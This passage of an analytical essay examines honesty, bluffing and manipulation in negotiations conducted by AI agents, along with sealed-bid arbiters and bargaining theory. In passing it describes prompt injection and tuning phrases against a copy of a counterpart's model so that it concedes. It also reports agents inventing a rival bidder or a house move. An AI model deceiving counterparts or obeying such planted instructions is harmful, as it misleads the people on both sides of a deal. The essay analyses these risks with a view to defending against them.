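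The exception can be narrow in practice. Stinson, another law firm, gives the example of a lawyer negotiating to buy a company, with authority to pay $15 a share and an expert valuation of $15. He wants to say that the shares are worth only $10 and that $12 is "all I will offer". The comment's wording seems to cover both statements, since the first estimates value and the second concerns what he would pay. But if he added that his expert had valued the shares at $10, he would be lying about a fact. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* also treats a specific, verifiable false claim as more than posturing. Minnesota's rule is stricter as written. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* forbids false statements of fact, even immaterial ones, and under its comment a misleading half-truth can count as a misrepresentation.

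If Anthropic's aim is a fair outcome, these rules would be less useful to it than the news reports suggest. Rule 4.1 restricts what a lawyer may say but not the outcome. A lawyer who gets $79 for the desk without misstating a fact has broken no rule, even though the buyer keeps only $1 of the $30 surplus.

The rule also covers only statements that the lawyer knows are false, which would leave a large gap if it were applied to language models. A model can invent a rival bidder by accident, which lawyers rarely do. One of the Project Deal agents invented a house move in much the same way, and it isn't clear what it would mean to say that a model knew its claim was false. A better rule would let agents make claims about costs, rival offers or the goods only when the principal or a document has supplied the information. A principal could still lie to her agent and have it repeat the lie in good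 faith, but she would then be the one deceiving the counterpart and should answer for it.

### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a description of how the company wants Claude to behave that it uses in training, covers negotiation with another person's AI agent. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "without representing their interests in the negotiation". It should treat instructions in the other side's messages as information, not commands. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and may be suspicious of those that turn out to be adversarial.

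The constitution's honesty standard is much stricter than Rule 4.1. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", and this includes telling white lies. Deception includes creating a false impression with technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude may still withhold information, so when buying the desk it could refuse to discuss its limit, but it probably couldn't say that the limit was $60 when it was $80.

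A buyer who says "$60 is all I can pay" when that is false seems to be deceiving the seller, even if everyone knows that buyers misstate their limits. Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. It exempts statements that both speakers know are not sincere, such as lines in a role-play, and a lawyer might argue that this exemption covers the buyer's claim. But the claim gets the buyer a better price only if the seller at least partly believes it, in which case he has been misled without agreeing to it.

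An agent that can't bluff has to be careful about when it stays silent. Suppose it states its limit whenever the truth would help and otherwise declines to discuss it. A seller who has met it a few times will learn that silence means there is more money available. The agent can protect its principal only by declining to discuss her limit every time, including when she can't pay more than $60 and would benefit if the seller knew.

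Anthropic acknowledges that Claude won't always live up to the document. It wrote the document for its general-access models, so some specialised models don't fully fit it. A counterpart who learns that an agent runs on Claude has some reason to expect honesty but can't be sure of it.

OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) lists the danger that a third party might mislead the assistant, for instance with malicious instructions hidden in a website. To prevent this, it tells the model to follow a chain of command that ranks whose instructions count. This protects a principal from her counterpart's agent. For protecting the counterpart, the document's most important feature is its distinction between root-level rules and defaults that users or developers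 can override. A default of honesty does little to protect a seller if the buyer, who would profit from a lie, can switch it off, so sellers should want honesty towards outsiders to be a rule that no principal can change.

### Where bluffing ends and manipulation begins

The table applies both sets of rules to the desk sale, where the limits are $50 and $80.

| Tactic | Example | Lawyer under Rule 4.1 | Claude under its constitution |
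|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | The buyer offers $55, rejects two counteroffers and starts to leave | allowed | allowed |
| Bluffing | The buyer says she can't pay more than $60 | allowed | probably forbidden |
| Deception | The seller invents a rival offer of $75 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Manipulation | The seller makes a timid buyer feel guilty for wasting his afternoon, until she agrees to $78 | not covered, unless he misstates a fact | forbidden |

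A bluff is also a kind of deception, since it creates a false belief, but it has its own row because it concerns only the speaker's limit or intentions, and an experienced listener expects it. The manipulative seller may not have said anything false. His afternoon may really have been wasted, but that doesn't affect what the desk is worth or whether she can get one elsewhere.

One way to tell these tactics apart is to ask whether they would still work if the counterpart knew what the agent was doing and why. Walking away would still work, because the seller really would lose the sale. The invented offer would stop working if the buyer knew the seller had made it up, and the guilt would stop working if the buyer saw that the seller was using it to raise the price.

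Whether an agent's warmth is manipulative depends less on whether it is sincere than on whether the agent uses it to get around the buyer's judgement. A friendly seller's agent that asks what the buyer needs may learn that she needs fast delivery, and she loses nothing by knowing that it is being pleasant because it wants a sale. In the MIT competition, the Therapist 2.0 prompt instead called for using warmth to gather information to exploit. A buyer might mention in a friendly chat that she has already sold her old desk and has nowhere to work, and the agent might then raise the price. She would not have told it this if she had known its plan.

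High opening prices are harder to classify. A seller might ask $95 only because he knows that some models, such as GPT-4, tend to settle higher after a high opening, and the tactic would fail if he explained it. Yet hardly anyone would ban high asking prices. The buyer can see the price and ignore it, and enforcing a ban would require proof of why the seller chose it. The disclosure test is therefore too broad, and a workable rule would have to allow open tactics that a reasonably careful counterpart can resist.

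That tolerance shouldn't extend to every tactic that doesn't involve lying. A firm could practise on a copy of its counterpart's model and find a phrase that makes the model concede for no good reason. The phrase might contain no false claim, but it would work only because of a defect in the model. Prompt injection is the clearest example.

Emotional pressure isn't always manipulative either. If another customer really is coming at five, telling a nervous buyer may frighten her, but she also needs to know it. Anthropic allows appeals to emotion or self-interest when they are accurate and relevant. That rule would permit this warning but not the complaint about the wasted afternoon.

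### How persuasive AI has become

A seller's agent could also overwhelm a buyer with claims about the desk, all relevant and perhaps all true. The best evidence on how well that works comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first appeared June 2026). The researchers paid people to discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale.

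The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even then, the AI moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

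The AI also raised more money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

Most of the advantage seems to come from how much information the AI could supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that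 were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

This doesn't show that the AI manipulated anyone. The researchers had told it to persuade people by giving them information, which is a reason to change one's mind. But a person can't check 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. A firm that had its agent make so many claims because customers couldn't check them would be exploiting that weakness, even if most of the claims were true.

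The experiment also differs from haggling over a desk. People had no money at stake in the policy discussions and at most £1 in the donation test, and they weren't trying to get anything from the persuader in return. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better than the experts they tested. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but that would be little help to a buyer who signed within minutes.

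More importantly, the targets of persuasion were human. Vaccaro told the Financial Times, according to Clubic, that different tactics work against AI agents than against people. An agent can read 37 claims without tiring, but may then obey a disguised instruction that no person would take seriously. The results apply best when a company's agent bargains directly with a customer, or when an agent forwards the other side's arguments to its principal for approval. In the second case, consulting the principal can expose her to the persuasion her agent was supposed to handle.

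### Why both sides might want a rule

A price ought to depend on what the two sides want and what alternatives they have. A price of $75 for a desk reflects the buyer's situation if she pays it because she needs a desk tomorrow and no other shop has one, but it reflects the seller's spending on software if she pays it because his agent is more persuasive. On a larger scale, Hackenburg and colleagues worry that persuasive AI could favour whoever can afford the best systems or the companies that supply them. They also think cheap AI could instead help small charities compete with rich ones.

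A ban on manipulation would not achieve everything this argument calls for, because a skilled agent can also get a better price honestly, by choosing a good opening offer or conceding slowly. That skill has no more to do with the principal's needs than skill at making people feel guilty, so anyone who wants prices to reflect only interests would have to object to haggling as well. Still, the counterpart can at least assess an honest argument, so a ban would remove the part of the advantage that is hardest to defend against.

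Mutual manipulation also wastes money. Suppose the two sides would otherwise split the $30 surplus evenly, but either can spend $4 to manipulate the other, perhaps on a better model and research into the other side's weaknesses. Manipulation moves $8 from the victim to the manipulator. If only the buyer does it, she gets $19 (15 + 8 − 4) and the seller gets $7. If both do it, the transfers cancel out and each has still spent $4.

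| | Seller doesn't manipulate | Seller manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't manipulate | $15 each | buyer $7, seller $19 |
| Buyer manipulates | buyer $19, seller $7 | $11 each |

Whatever the seller does, the buyer gains $4 by manipulating him, and the seller gains the same by manipulating the buyer. If both do it, they end up with $11 each instead of the $15 they could have had. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod's tournaments, and it explains why two selfish parties might both welcome a rule that binds them.

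How much they would welcome it depends on the invented costs. Software can send messages for almost nothing, so manipulating might plausibly cost 50 cents instead of $4. Both sides would then still get $14.50 when both manipulate, so little would be directly wasted, but the gain from being the only manipulator would rise from $4 to $7.50. Cheap AI therefore weakens the argument from waste, at least if neither side spends anything on defence.

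They probably would spend something, and the most obvious defence is to limit what the agents can discuss. A buyer who fears that a seller's agent can talk her agent into anything may allow her agent to exchange only prices. The two agents then never discuss delivery, so the buyer and seller lose the $15 of surplus that the faster van would have created, nearly twice the $8 that two manipulators waste in the table.

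The buyer may also decide not to negotiate. Suppose an honest seller would leave her with a gain of $15, while a manipulative one would get her to pay $110 for a desk worth $80 to her, a loss of $30. If a third of sellers are manipulative and she can't tell which, she breaks even on average. If more than a third are, she should stay away, and the honest sellers lose her business too.

People in that position can still deal with those they already trust. The same could happen in discussion generally. People who can't tell an honest argument from a manipulative one may listen only to a small circle and ignore good ideas from everyone else. A buyer who deals only with friends and regular suppliers misses a better desk from a stranger. A rule against manipulation would help her only if she had reason to believe strangers followed it.

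### Loyalty, poker and disarmament

An agent that refuses to bluff may cost its principal money, and she may feel let down. If saying "$60 is all I can pay" would have got her the desk for $60 instead of $65, the agent's honesty cost her $5. Her lawyer would have been free to make that claim. According to an article from the State Bar of Arizona, some writers on legal ethics regard deception as inherent in negotiation and think a zealous advocate should use every opportunity to deceive that the law allows.

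Even on that view, the law limits loyalty. A client can't order a lawyer to invent an eyewitness, however much the lie would help, and few people think lawyers are disloyal for refusing. An honest agent can still keep its principal's secrets, demand a high price and walk away. Ruthlessness without lying didn't bring much in Project Swap either, where it was worth 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Realtid. The $5 is still a real loss, so the company that supplies the agent should tell customers beforehand that the agent won't bluff. Anyone who minds can then do their own negotiating.

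The best-known case for bluffing is Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* essay, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* Carr compared business to poker, where players conceal their strength and nobody thinks worse of them for it. He argued that a false statement stops being a lie when everyone involved knows not to expect the truth, and that an executive who insists on private standards of honesty will lose to those who bluff.

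The ABA's exception for puffing rests on much the same idea, which reasonably describes two purchasing departments haggling over freight. It fits a first-time buyer less well, since she may never have agreed to bargain on those terms. It also does not justify manipulation. Poker players may bluff, but they may not mark the cards or look at an opponent's hand, and prompt injection is much closer to looking at an opponent's hand than to bluffing.

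Poker also differs from a sale because it only moves money between the players, while a sale can create value that a bluff destroys. Suppose a different buyer really can't pay more than $60. The seller would accept $50, so a sale would create $10 of value for them to share. But he has heard "$60 is all I can pay" from many people who then paid $75, so he holds out for $70 and she leaves. When everyone may bluff, people with little money have no way to be believed. This is a good argument against bluffing, even between experts. The case against manipulation is stronger, because an experienced seller can allow for a bluff but can't easily allow for an influence he hasn't noticed.

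A firm that accepts this argument may still refuse to be the first to give up manipulation. In the table, a buyer who gives it up while the seller keeps using it gets $7 instead of $11. An honest developer's customers would therefore get worse deals, and many would switch to a rival's agent.

A buyer who gives up manipulation can still protect herself against it. Suppose she spends $1 on filters that cut what the seller can take from her from $8 to $4. She ends up with $10, only $1 less than if she had manipulated him in return. The seller now spends $4 to gain $4, so he has no reason to manipulate her. Whether real defences are that cheap depends on the tactic, since even good filters can't detect a false price.

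The prospect of future deals also discourages manipulation. Suppose a firm manipulates a supplier and gets $19 once, but the supplier responds in kind in every later deal, so the firm gets $11 each time instead of $15. The firm gains $4 now and loses $4 in each later deal, so honesty is at least as profitable if there is always at least an even chance of another deal. Someone selling a single desk has no such reason to be honest, but the company whose model represents him does, because it deals with the same public in every sale. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for demanding so much honesty from Claude, which is in "an unusually repeated game". This incentive depends on reputation, which requires counterparts to know which model they are facing and to find out when it has lied.

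Many of them won't find out, which leads to the most practical objection, that if nobody can check whether the rule is followed, only honest people will follow it and cheats will profit by breaking it. A seller can't see whether $60 is the buyer's true limit, or tell whether her agent is being friendly to keep the talks going or to get him to reveal something.

AI agents are easier than people to check for bluffs and invented facts. An agent's limit is usually in its written instructions, while a human buyer's may exist only in her head, so an auditor who has the agent's instructions and messages can identify a bluff at once. The auditor can also check whether a rival offer the agent mentioned was in its instructions. Before release, developers can put a model through thousands of test negotiations and publish how often it lied, which no bar association can do with a lawyer. These checks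 work only if the firm lets someone see the records, and a firm that runs its own modified model can refuse.

Manipulation is harder to prove because it often depends on why an agent said something true. Some forms leave clear evidence, such as a message disguised as an instruction from the other agent's principal. Limits on message length and speed would curb others. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment lost its advantage when it had to write short messages at human speed, and a marketplace could easily enforce both limits when its customers negotiate for themselves. An agent could still use guilt and false friendship. A ban on these tactics would be nearly impossible to enforce between strangers, so a counterpart has to rely on how the developer trained the model, or on a procedure that sets the price without giving either agent a chance to persuade.

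## A fixed rule instead of haggling

If a formula sets the price, neither agent can talk the other into a worse one. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), by Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the technology company Cognizant, describes a program that collects each side's price limit in secret and calculates the price. The buyer's and seller's agents can talk freely, but nothing they say to each other enters the calculation.

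### How the arbiter sets a price

Hodjat's example is a traveller who wants a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz for no more than $1,000. Her agents can ask the agents of Airbnb, Expedia and Booking.com about their packages, but no price mentioned in these conversations is binding. To buy, her side gives the arbiter a mandate that nobody can change afterwards, containing her request and her private price ceiling. Ordinary code on each seller's side then submits a sealed bid with the lowest price that seller will accept. The language models on both sides are not allowed to fill in the ceiling or the bids.

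Booking.com lists its package at $1,050 and would accept $910. The traveller's ceiling is $1,000. The arbiter takes the lower of her ceiling and the list price, $1,000, and checks that it is at least $910. It then offers her the package at $955, the midpoint between $910 and $1,000. If she approves, the system reserves her money, confirms the booking and issues a receipt. If her ceiling had been $900, she would have received only a message that there was no agreement.

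This design rules out some of the worst mistakes in the earlier experiments. The agent can't spend more than $1,000, and a seller's story about another customer has no effect on the price. The list price also acts as a cap. In the shop simulation, buyers with generous budgets sometimes paid more than the list price. Here, a traveller with $1,200 to spend would pay $980, halfway between $910 and the list price of $1,050. But the seller chooses the list price, so if Booking.com raised it to $1,200, the same traveller would pay $1,055.

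The conversations still affect which packages the traveller considers and whether she approves one. A seller's agent could exaggerate the view from the room, or use prompt injection to steer her agent away from a rival. The arbiter is only a company's demonstration, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs with real customers.

### Why the formula gives the midpoint

Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that two parties should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. At a price of p dollars, the traveller gains 1,000 − p and the seller gains p − 910, so the arbiter chooses the price that maximises (1,000 − p) × (p − 910). At $930 the product is 70 × 20 = 1,400, at $945 it is 55 × 35 = 1,925, and at $955 it is 45 × 45 = 2,025.

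No other price gives a larger product. The two gains always add up to $90, so if one side gets d dollars more than $45, the other gets d dollars less. The product is then (45 + d) × (45 − d) = 2,025 − d², which is largest when d is zero.

Nash arrived at the product by listing conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and showing that only this rule meets them all. The parties should never pass over a deal that would be better for both, and parties in identical positions should gain equally. The settlement shouldn't depend on the scale used to measure either party's satisfaction, and it shouldn't change if a deal the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway is ruled out.

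Nash's theory measures a gain by its value to the person who receives it, which may not be proportional to the money. A small hotel worried about an empty room might care far more about its first $20 of profit than about the next $20. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its gain, the product is largest at $940, and the hotel gets only $30 of the $90. The general theory therefore favours the side that would be hurt less by losing the deal. Cognizant's arbiter counts every dollar equally for both sides, which happens to protect the worried hotel.

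### How each side can gain by misreporting

The arbiter divides the $90 equally only if both sides report their true limits. If the traveller reports $940 instead of $1,000, the price falls to $925 and she gains $75. If she is honest and the seller reports $970 instead of $910, the price rises to $985 and the seller gains $75. If both misreport, the seller's figure is above the traveller's, so they lose a deal worth $90.

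| | Seller reports $910 | Seller reports $970 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller reports $1,000 | $45 each | traveller $15, seller $75 |
| Traveller reports $940 | traveller $75, seller $15 | no deal |

Cognizant acknowledges that the rule doesn't guarantee truthful bids. But misreporting isn't always better. If the seller has already exaggerated, the traveller does better by reporting $1,000 and taking the $15. She doesn't know what the seller has reported, so she has to guess how far she can lower her figure without losing the trip.

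Entering $940 is a lie if the arbiter asks for the most she would pay, just like the desk buyer's "$60 is all I can pay". It isn't a lie if the arbiter asks for a bid, because a bid makes no claim about her limit.

Bargaining skill still matters when the agents are barred from choosing the figures, because somebody has to choose them. A hotel chain can use thousands of past bookings to calculate how far above its real floor to bid, but someone who books one trip a year can only guess. She might have wanted an agent to do that kind of calculation for her.

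Because the price is halfway between the two sealed bids, each side can also use it to work out the limit that the other's bid was meant to hide. A traveller who reported $1,000 and receives an offer of $955 can double the offer and subtract her own figure to find the seller's floor (2 × 955 − 1,000 = 910). She could then decline, submit a new request with a ceiling of $911 and get the package for $910.50. The seller can find her ceiling the same way, and may remember it when she books again.

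Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), which followed in November, describes a demonstration in which a customer's agent books a room at the Seabreeze Inn through the arbiter, then fails to get one on different dates at a lower maximum price. As a partial remedy, the software restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking, so a customer can't keep changing her maximum to find the lowest price the hotel will accept. She might still get around this by adding a night or opening a second account.

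### What strategic bidders lose

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out how self-interested people would bid under such a rule. Both sides submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. In the best-known case, each side knows only its own value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or from $0 to $100 when scaled up.

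In equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of her limit plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of his limit plus $25. The desk buyer's limit is $80, so she offers $61.67. The seller's limit is $50, so he asks for $58.33, and they trade at $60. If the seller's limit were $60, he would ask for $65 and there would be no sale, even though a sale would have made the two of them $20 better off in total.

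The buyer has no reason to go below $61.67. Lowering her offer by a dollar would save her 50 cents whenever they traded, which happens 55% of the time, so about 27 cents on average. But it would also lose the 1.5% of sellers whose asking price falls within that dollar. She would have gained about $18 from each of those sales, so the average loss is also about 27 cents. If she went any lower, she would lose more than she saved.

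When both sides bid this way, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, or 1/4 on the original scale. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, report that the remaining deals yield 84% of the maximum surplus.

The 84% is an upper limit, since the same rule has other equilibria that do worse. It also assumes that both sides are equally calculating. If buyers reported their true values and sellers knew it, a seller with a limit of $50 would do best to ask for $66.67, and the desk buyer would pay $73.33. Across all values, the two sides would then realise about 89% of the possible surplus, but sellers would get three quarters of it. Honest customers facing a well-informed firm would therefore receive much less than if they were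 as calculating as the firm.

The equilibrium also requires people to walk away from deals that would benefit both sides. In 7 out of 32 pairings, the two offers would show that the buyer values the item more than the seller does, but not by enough to trade. If the parties saw those offers, they would want to try again, and if they expected a second chance, they would bid differently the first time. An arbiter can prevent this by keeping the offers sealed and refusing another attempt. Ausubel and colleagues add that talking beforehand may upset the equilibrium. A buyer who values the item at less than $25 already knows she will get nothing under this rule, so she has good reason to suggest a different one.

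### Why no procedure is perfect

A cleverer formula wouldn't recover all the lost deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one buyer and one seller of a single item, under these assumptions:

- Each side knows its own value but not the other's, and one value gives no information about the other.
- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so the parties can't be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.
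- Both sides care only about their average gain and not about risk.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose by it.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that self-interested parties trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then. The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and methods not yet invented.

It can cover so much because of an argument called the revelation principle. However elaborate the haggling, if each side follows its best strategy, a program could ask both sides for their true values, work out what each would have done, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying to the program, because the lie would only make it play a worse strategy on that side's behalf. A program that gives neither side a reason to lie can therefore achieve anything that haggling can, so it is enough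 to prove that no such program is perfect.

The sealed-bid game has an honest equivalent of this kind. The program adds the two true values and $50, then divides by three, which gives a price of $60 for the desk. It refuses any trade unless the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. The buyer can safely report $80 because the procedure is incentive compatible, meaning that each side does best by reporting its true value. But it rules out the same deals that were lost in the sealed-bid game. If the program allowed those deals, the buyer would again have a reason to understate her value.

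The theorem is about incentives, so honest people can still do better. Two parties who always reported their true limits would complete every worthwhile deal under Cognizant's midpoint rule. Training AI agents to be honest would help less than it seems, because the principal supplies the limit and can lie to her agent.

The theorem also doesn't apply when both sides know that a deal is worthwhile, as in the supply contracts of Liang and Xu. If every traveller would pay at least $950 and every seller would accept $920, a fixed price of $935 would always work. The theorem can also fail when each value is one of a few fixed amounts. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is either $1 or $4 and a buyer whose value is either $0 or $3. At a fixed price of $2, they trade only when the seller's value is $1 and the buyer's is $3, which is the only case where a sale is worthwhile.

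### How much different procedures lose

The size of the loss depends on how the values are distributed. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure without a subsidy always captures at least half of the surplus. They also found cases where it captures barely more than half. But the best procedure is often complicated and requires knowing the exact probability of each value, which a real marketplace operator wouldn't know.

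For values spread evenly from $0 to $100, the calculation is easy enough to compare several procedures.

| Procedure | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|
| Midpoint rule, both sides honest | 100% |
| Midpoint rule, both sides strategic, at best | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50, which either side can refuse | 75% |
| Seller names a price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it | 75% |
| Broker who maximises his own profit | 50% |

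A fixed price does surprisingly well for a procedure that requires no bids. It also makes honesty the best choice whatever the other side does, whereas the honest version of the sealed-bid game requires each side to expect honesty from the other. According to Liu and colleagues, fixed prices, including ones drawn at random, are the only procedures that make honesty the best choice regardless of the other side's behavior without a subsidy or forced participation. In this example, the arbiter's formula can beat a neutral fixed price by at most nine percentage points, which may not justify much extra software. If the seller sets the price, the total surplus is the same, but the seller keeps two thirds of it.

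Cognizant expects that third-party companies trusted by both sides will have to provide arbiters, but such a company could profit by blocking worthwhile trades. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis, a broker who controls the only route to a deal makes the most money by blocking every trade in which the two sides' values are less than $50 apart. This halves the surplus, and the broker keeps half of what remains. A company that charged a small fixed fee would do less harm, but both sides would need some way to check that it was applying the published formula.

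### More traders or an outside sponsor

Competition reduces the incentive to misreport, because a trader who exaggerates is likely to lose the trade to someone else. With ten times as many buyers and sellers, misreporting falls to roughly a tenth of its former level and the lost surplus to roughly a hundredth, according to results that Ausubel and colleagues summarise.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 1992 method that makes honesty the best choice by giving up at most one deal. Suppose three buyers value identical desks at $100, $90 and $70, and three sellers would accept $40, $50 and $65. The market operator cancels the deal between the $70 buyer and the $65 seller and uses their figures as prices. The other two buyers each pay $70, and the other two sellers each receive $65. None of these four can improve their price by lying, because someone else's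 figure sets it. The cancelled deal loses $5 of a possible $105 in surplus, and the operator keeps $5 from each sale. This works only if the desks are interchangeable and the traders don't secretly coordinate.

Cognizant's arbiter could make more use of competition between sellers. If three sellers have floors of $910, $925 and $940 for equivalent trips, the traveller with a ceiling of $1,000 receives offers of $955, $962.50 and $970. In an auction where the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, she would pay $925, and the sellers would have no reason to exaggerate their floors.

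The theorem doesn't apply if an outside sponsor subsidizes the trade, even with no additional traders. When the desk is sold, the buyer pays the seller's limit of $50, the seller receives the buyer's limit of $80, and the sponsor pays the $30 difference. Each side's reported limit affects whether they trade but not what that side pays or receives, so neither gains by lying, and every worthwhile deal goes ahead.

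The subsidy costs far more than the surplus it recovers. When values range from $0 to $100, the smallest sufficient subsidy under Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula averages $16.67 per pair, as much as the entire possible surplus. The best unsubsidised procedure loses only about $2.60 of that surplus per pair. The rest of the sponsor's money isn't wasted, since the traders receive it, but few sponsors would want to give it to them. A marketplace couldn't simply recover the cost through fees on the same traders, because the money would then no longer come from outside.

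The sponsor must also trust the buyer and seller not to collude. Two friends could report that the buyer values a desk at $100 and the seller would sell it for $0. The buyer would then pay nothing, and the seller would receive $100 from the sponsor, which they could split. With AI agents, one person could control both accounts and repeat this thousands of times.

### A mediator that both sides trust

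A mediator who knows both limits can see at once whether a deal is possible, but a promise of secrecy isn't enough to make both sides report their limits truthfully. The theorem already allows for a perfectly discreet mediator. The traveller still understates her ceiling because the figure affects what she pays, even if only the mediator sees it.

Secrecy still solves other problems, such as how to sell an invention. An inventor may have to explain an idea before a buyer will pay for it, but a buyer who has heard the idea can use it for free, so the inventor explains nothing and there is no sale. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that both sides' AI agents examine the invention and bargain inside secure hardware, which reveals only the outcome. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention and commits the payment together. Otherwise, the buyer learns nothing they could copy.

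The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the computer's owner. Before sending any secrets, each side can obtain cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that researchers have still demonstrated attacks that recover information from traces such as timing and memory use patterns. One response, according to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), is to split the secret among several independent hardware providers, so that breaking into one doesn't reveal it. Spending caps limit the damage if an agent bargains badly.

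People who use this system must trust the chip makers and whoever inspected the program. If the program is a simple formula, an expert can read it and predict every result. If it is a language model, the proof shows which model is running but not whether that model treats both sides fairly. Either side might also manipulate the model, for example by hiding an instruction in a description of its needs. Hardware security can't prevent this, because the instruction is part of the input the model is supposed to receive.

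Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose a mediator that influences which agents people choose before the bargaining starts and doesn't need to know anyone's limit. In their invented example, two firms negotiate a contract, and one can add a market-price tool that strengthens its position. When each firm chooses what is best for itself, their combined payoff is 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, the total rises to 8.47, but the payoff of the firm that would have used it drops from 3.90 to 3.85.

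They also used average results from simulated bargaining between 13 older models. Allowing only models from Google's Gemini family raised the combined payoff from self-interested choices by about 11%. This required excluding one weak Gemini model, because allowing it created another stable outcome that was worse than no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for people who followed the advice, raised the total by about 30%. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total, so this method too needs a sponsor. Both methods require people to trust the platform's choice of models, even though the platform may sell those models itself.

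### What a price formula leaves out

The arbiter's formula compares only two prices. Cognizant lists timing, quality, cancellation terms, loyalty benefits and risk among the factors the formula may fail to represent. For example, a traveller whose mother is ill might value free cancellation at $60, while it would cost the hotel only $15. Adding it would create $45 of surplus, but the traveller's ceiling of $1,000 and the hotel's floor of $910 don't reflect this.

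A more elaborate formula could include cancellation. Each side would give a value to every combination of terms, and the program would pick the combination and price with the largest product of the two sides' gains. A computer could check the 720 possible deals in the Aberdeen sports-zone game almost instantly, but getting people to value them all accurately would be hard, since many can't fully describe what they want from a house or a book. More terms also create more ways to misreport. A buyer could overstate how much she cares about one term and then "give it up" in exchange for another, as Lewis and colleagues' bot did.

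A fixed rule also works only for terms that someone has put on the list. A tenant may want to move in before her lease starts to look after the landlord's cat, which saves him the cost of a cat-sitter. The designer of a rental form is unlikely to think of including that. People usually find such arrangements by explaining why they want something, which lets the other side suggest another way to provide it.

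A buyer's needs can also affect how generous a seller wants to be. Mark, who wanted his Project Deal agent to be nice, could give an arbiter a low floor. But the formula would set the same terms for a colleague taking up a new hobby and for someone planning to resell the item. To treat them differently, he would need to know why each wanted it.

Numbers alone are nearly enough for a negotiation when the agents already know which terms they have to agree on. When Liang and Xu stopped their agents from using words, the agents only had to work out a quantity and a payment, so the result is little evidence about negotiations over holidays or leases.

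Cognizant's arbiter still allows some conversation. The traveller's agent could ask about cancellation, learn that the hotel offers refundable rooms and request one in the mandate. But any change in her requirements means starting a new deal, so the agents can't settle the terms and the price together. The conversation may also affect the price indirectly. If her agent explains that her mother is ill, the hotel's system could record that refundable rooms are worth a lot to her and submit a higher floor. The language model wouldn't have chosen the number, but she would still pay more because of what her agent said. To prevent this, the hotel would have to calculate its bid without using the conversation, and the arbiter would need a way to verify that it had.

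Another approach lets agents discuss and choose prices but keeps binding offers separate from conversation. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested this in 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. An agent used one command to send a message and another to make an offer, so a price mentioned in passing couldn't become a commitment. The instructions also required it to calculate its gain before making or accepting an offer.

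When a worthwhile deal existed, every model broke its limit in less than 1% of negotiations. When no such deal existed, the rate for sellers ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1. The researchers did not run the same negotiations without the separate commands, so the required calculation may explain the low rates as much as the commands do. Agents could still discuss anything under this design, but the outcome depended on how well they haggled. The most successful sellers opened far above their cost and conceded gradually, while buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals.

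## What a fair negotiation between agents would require

Fairness in a delegated negotiation depends on more than how the two sides divide the surplus. A formula can split the surplus evenly between a traveller and a hotel even if the traveller's agent has booked the wrong week. Researchers began listing the other requirements long before language models could negotiate.

### Three published lists

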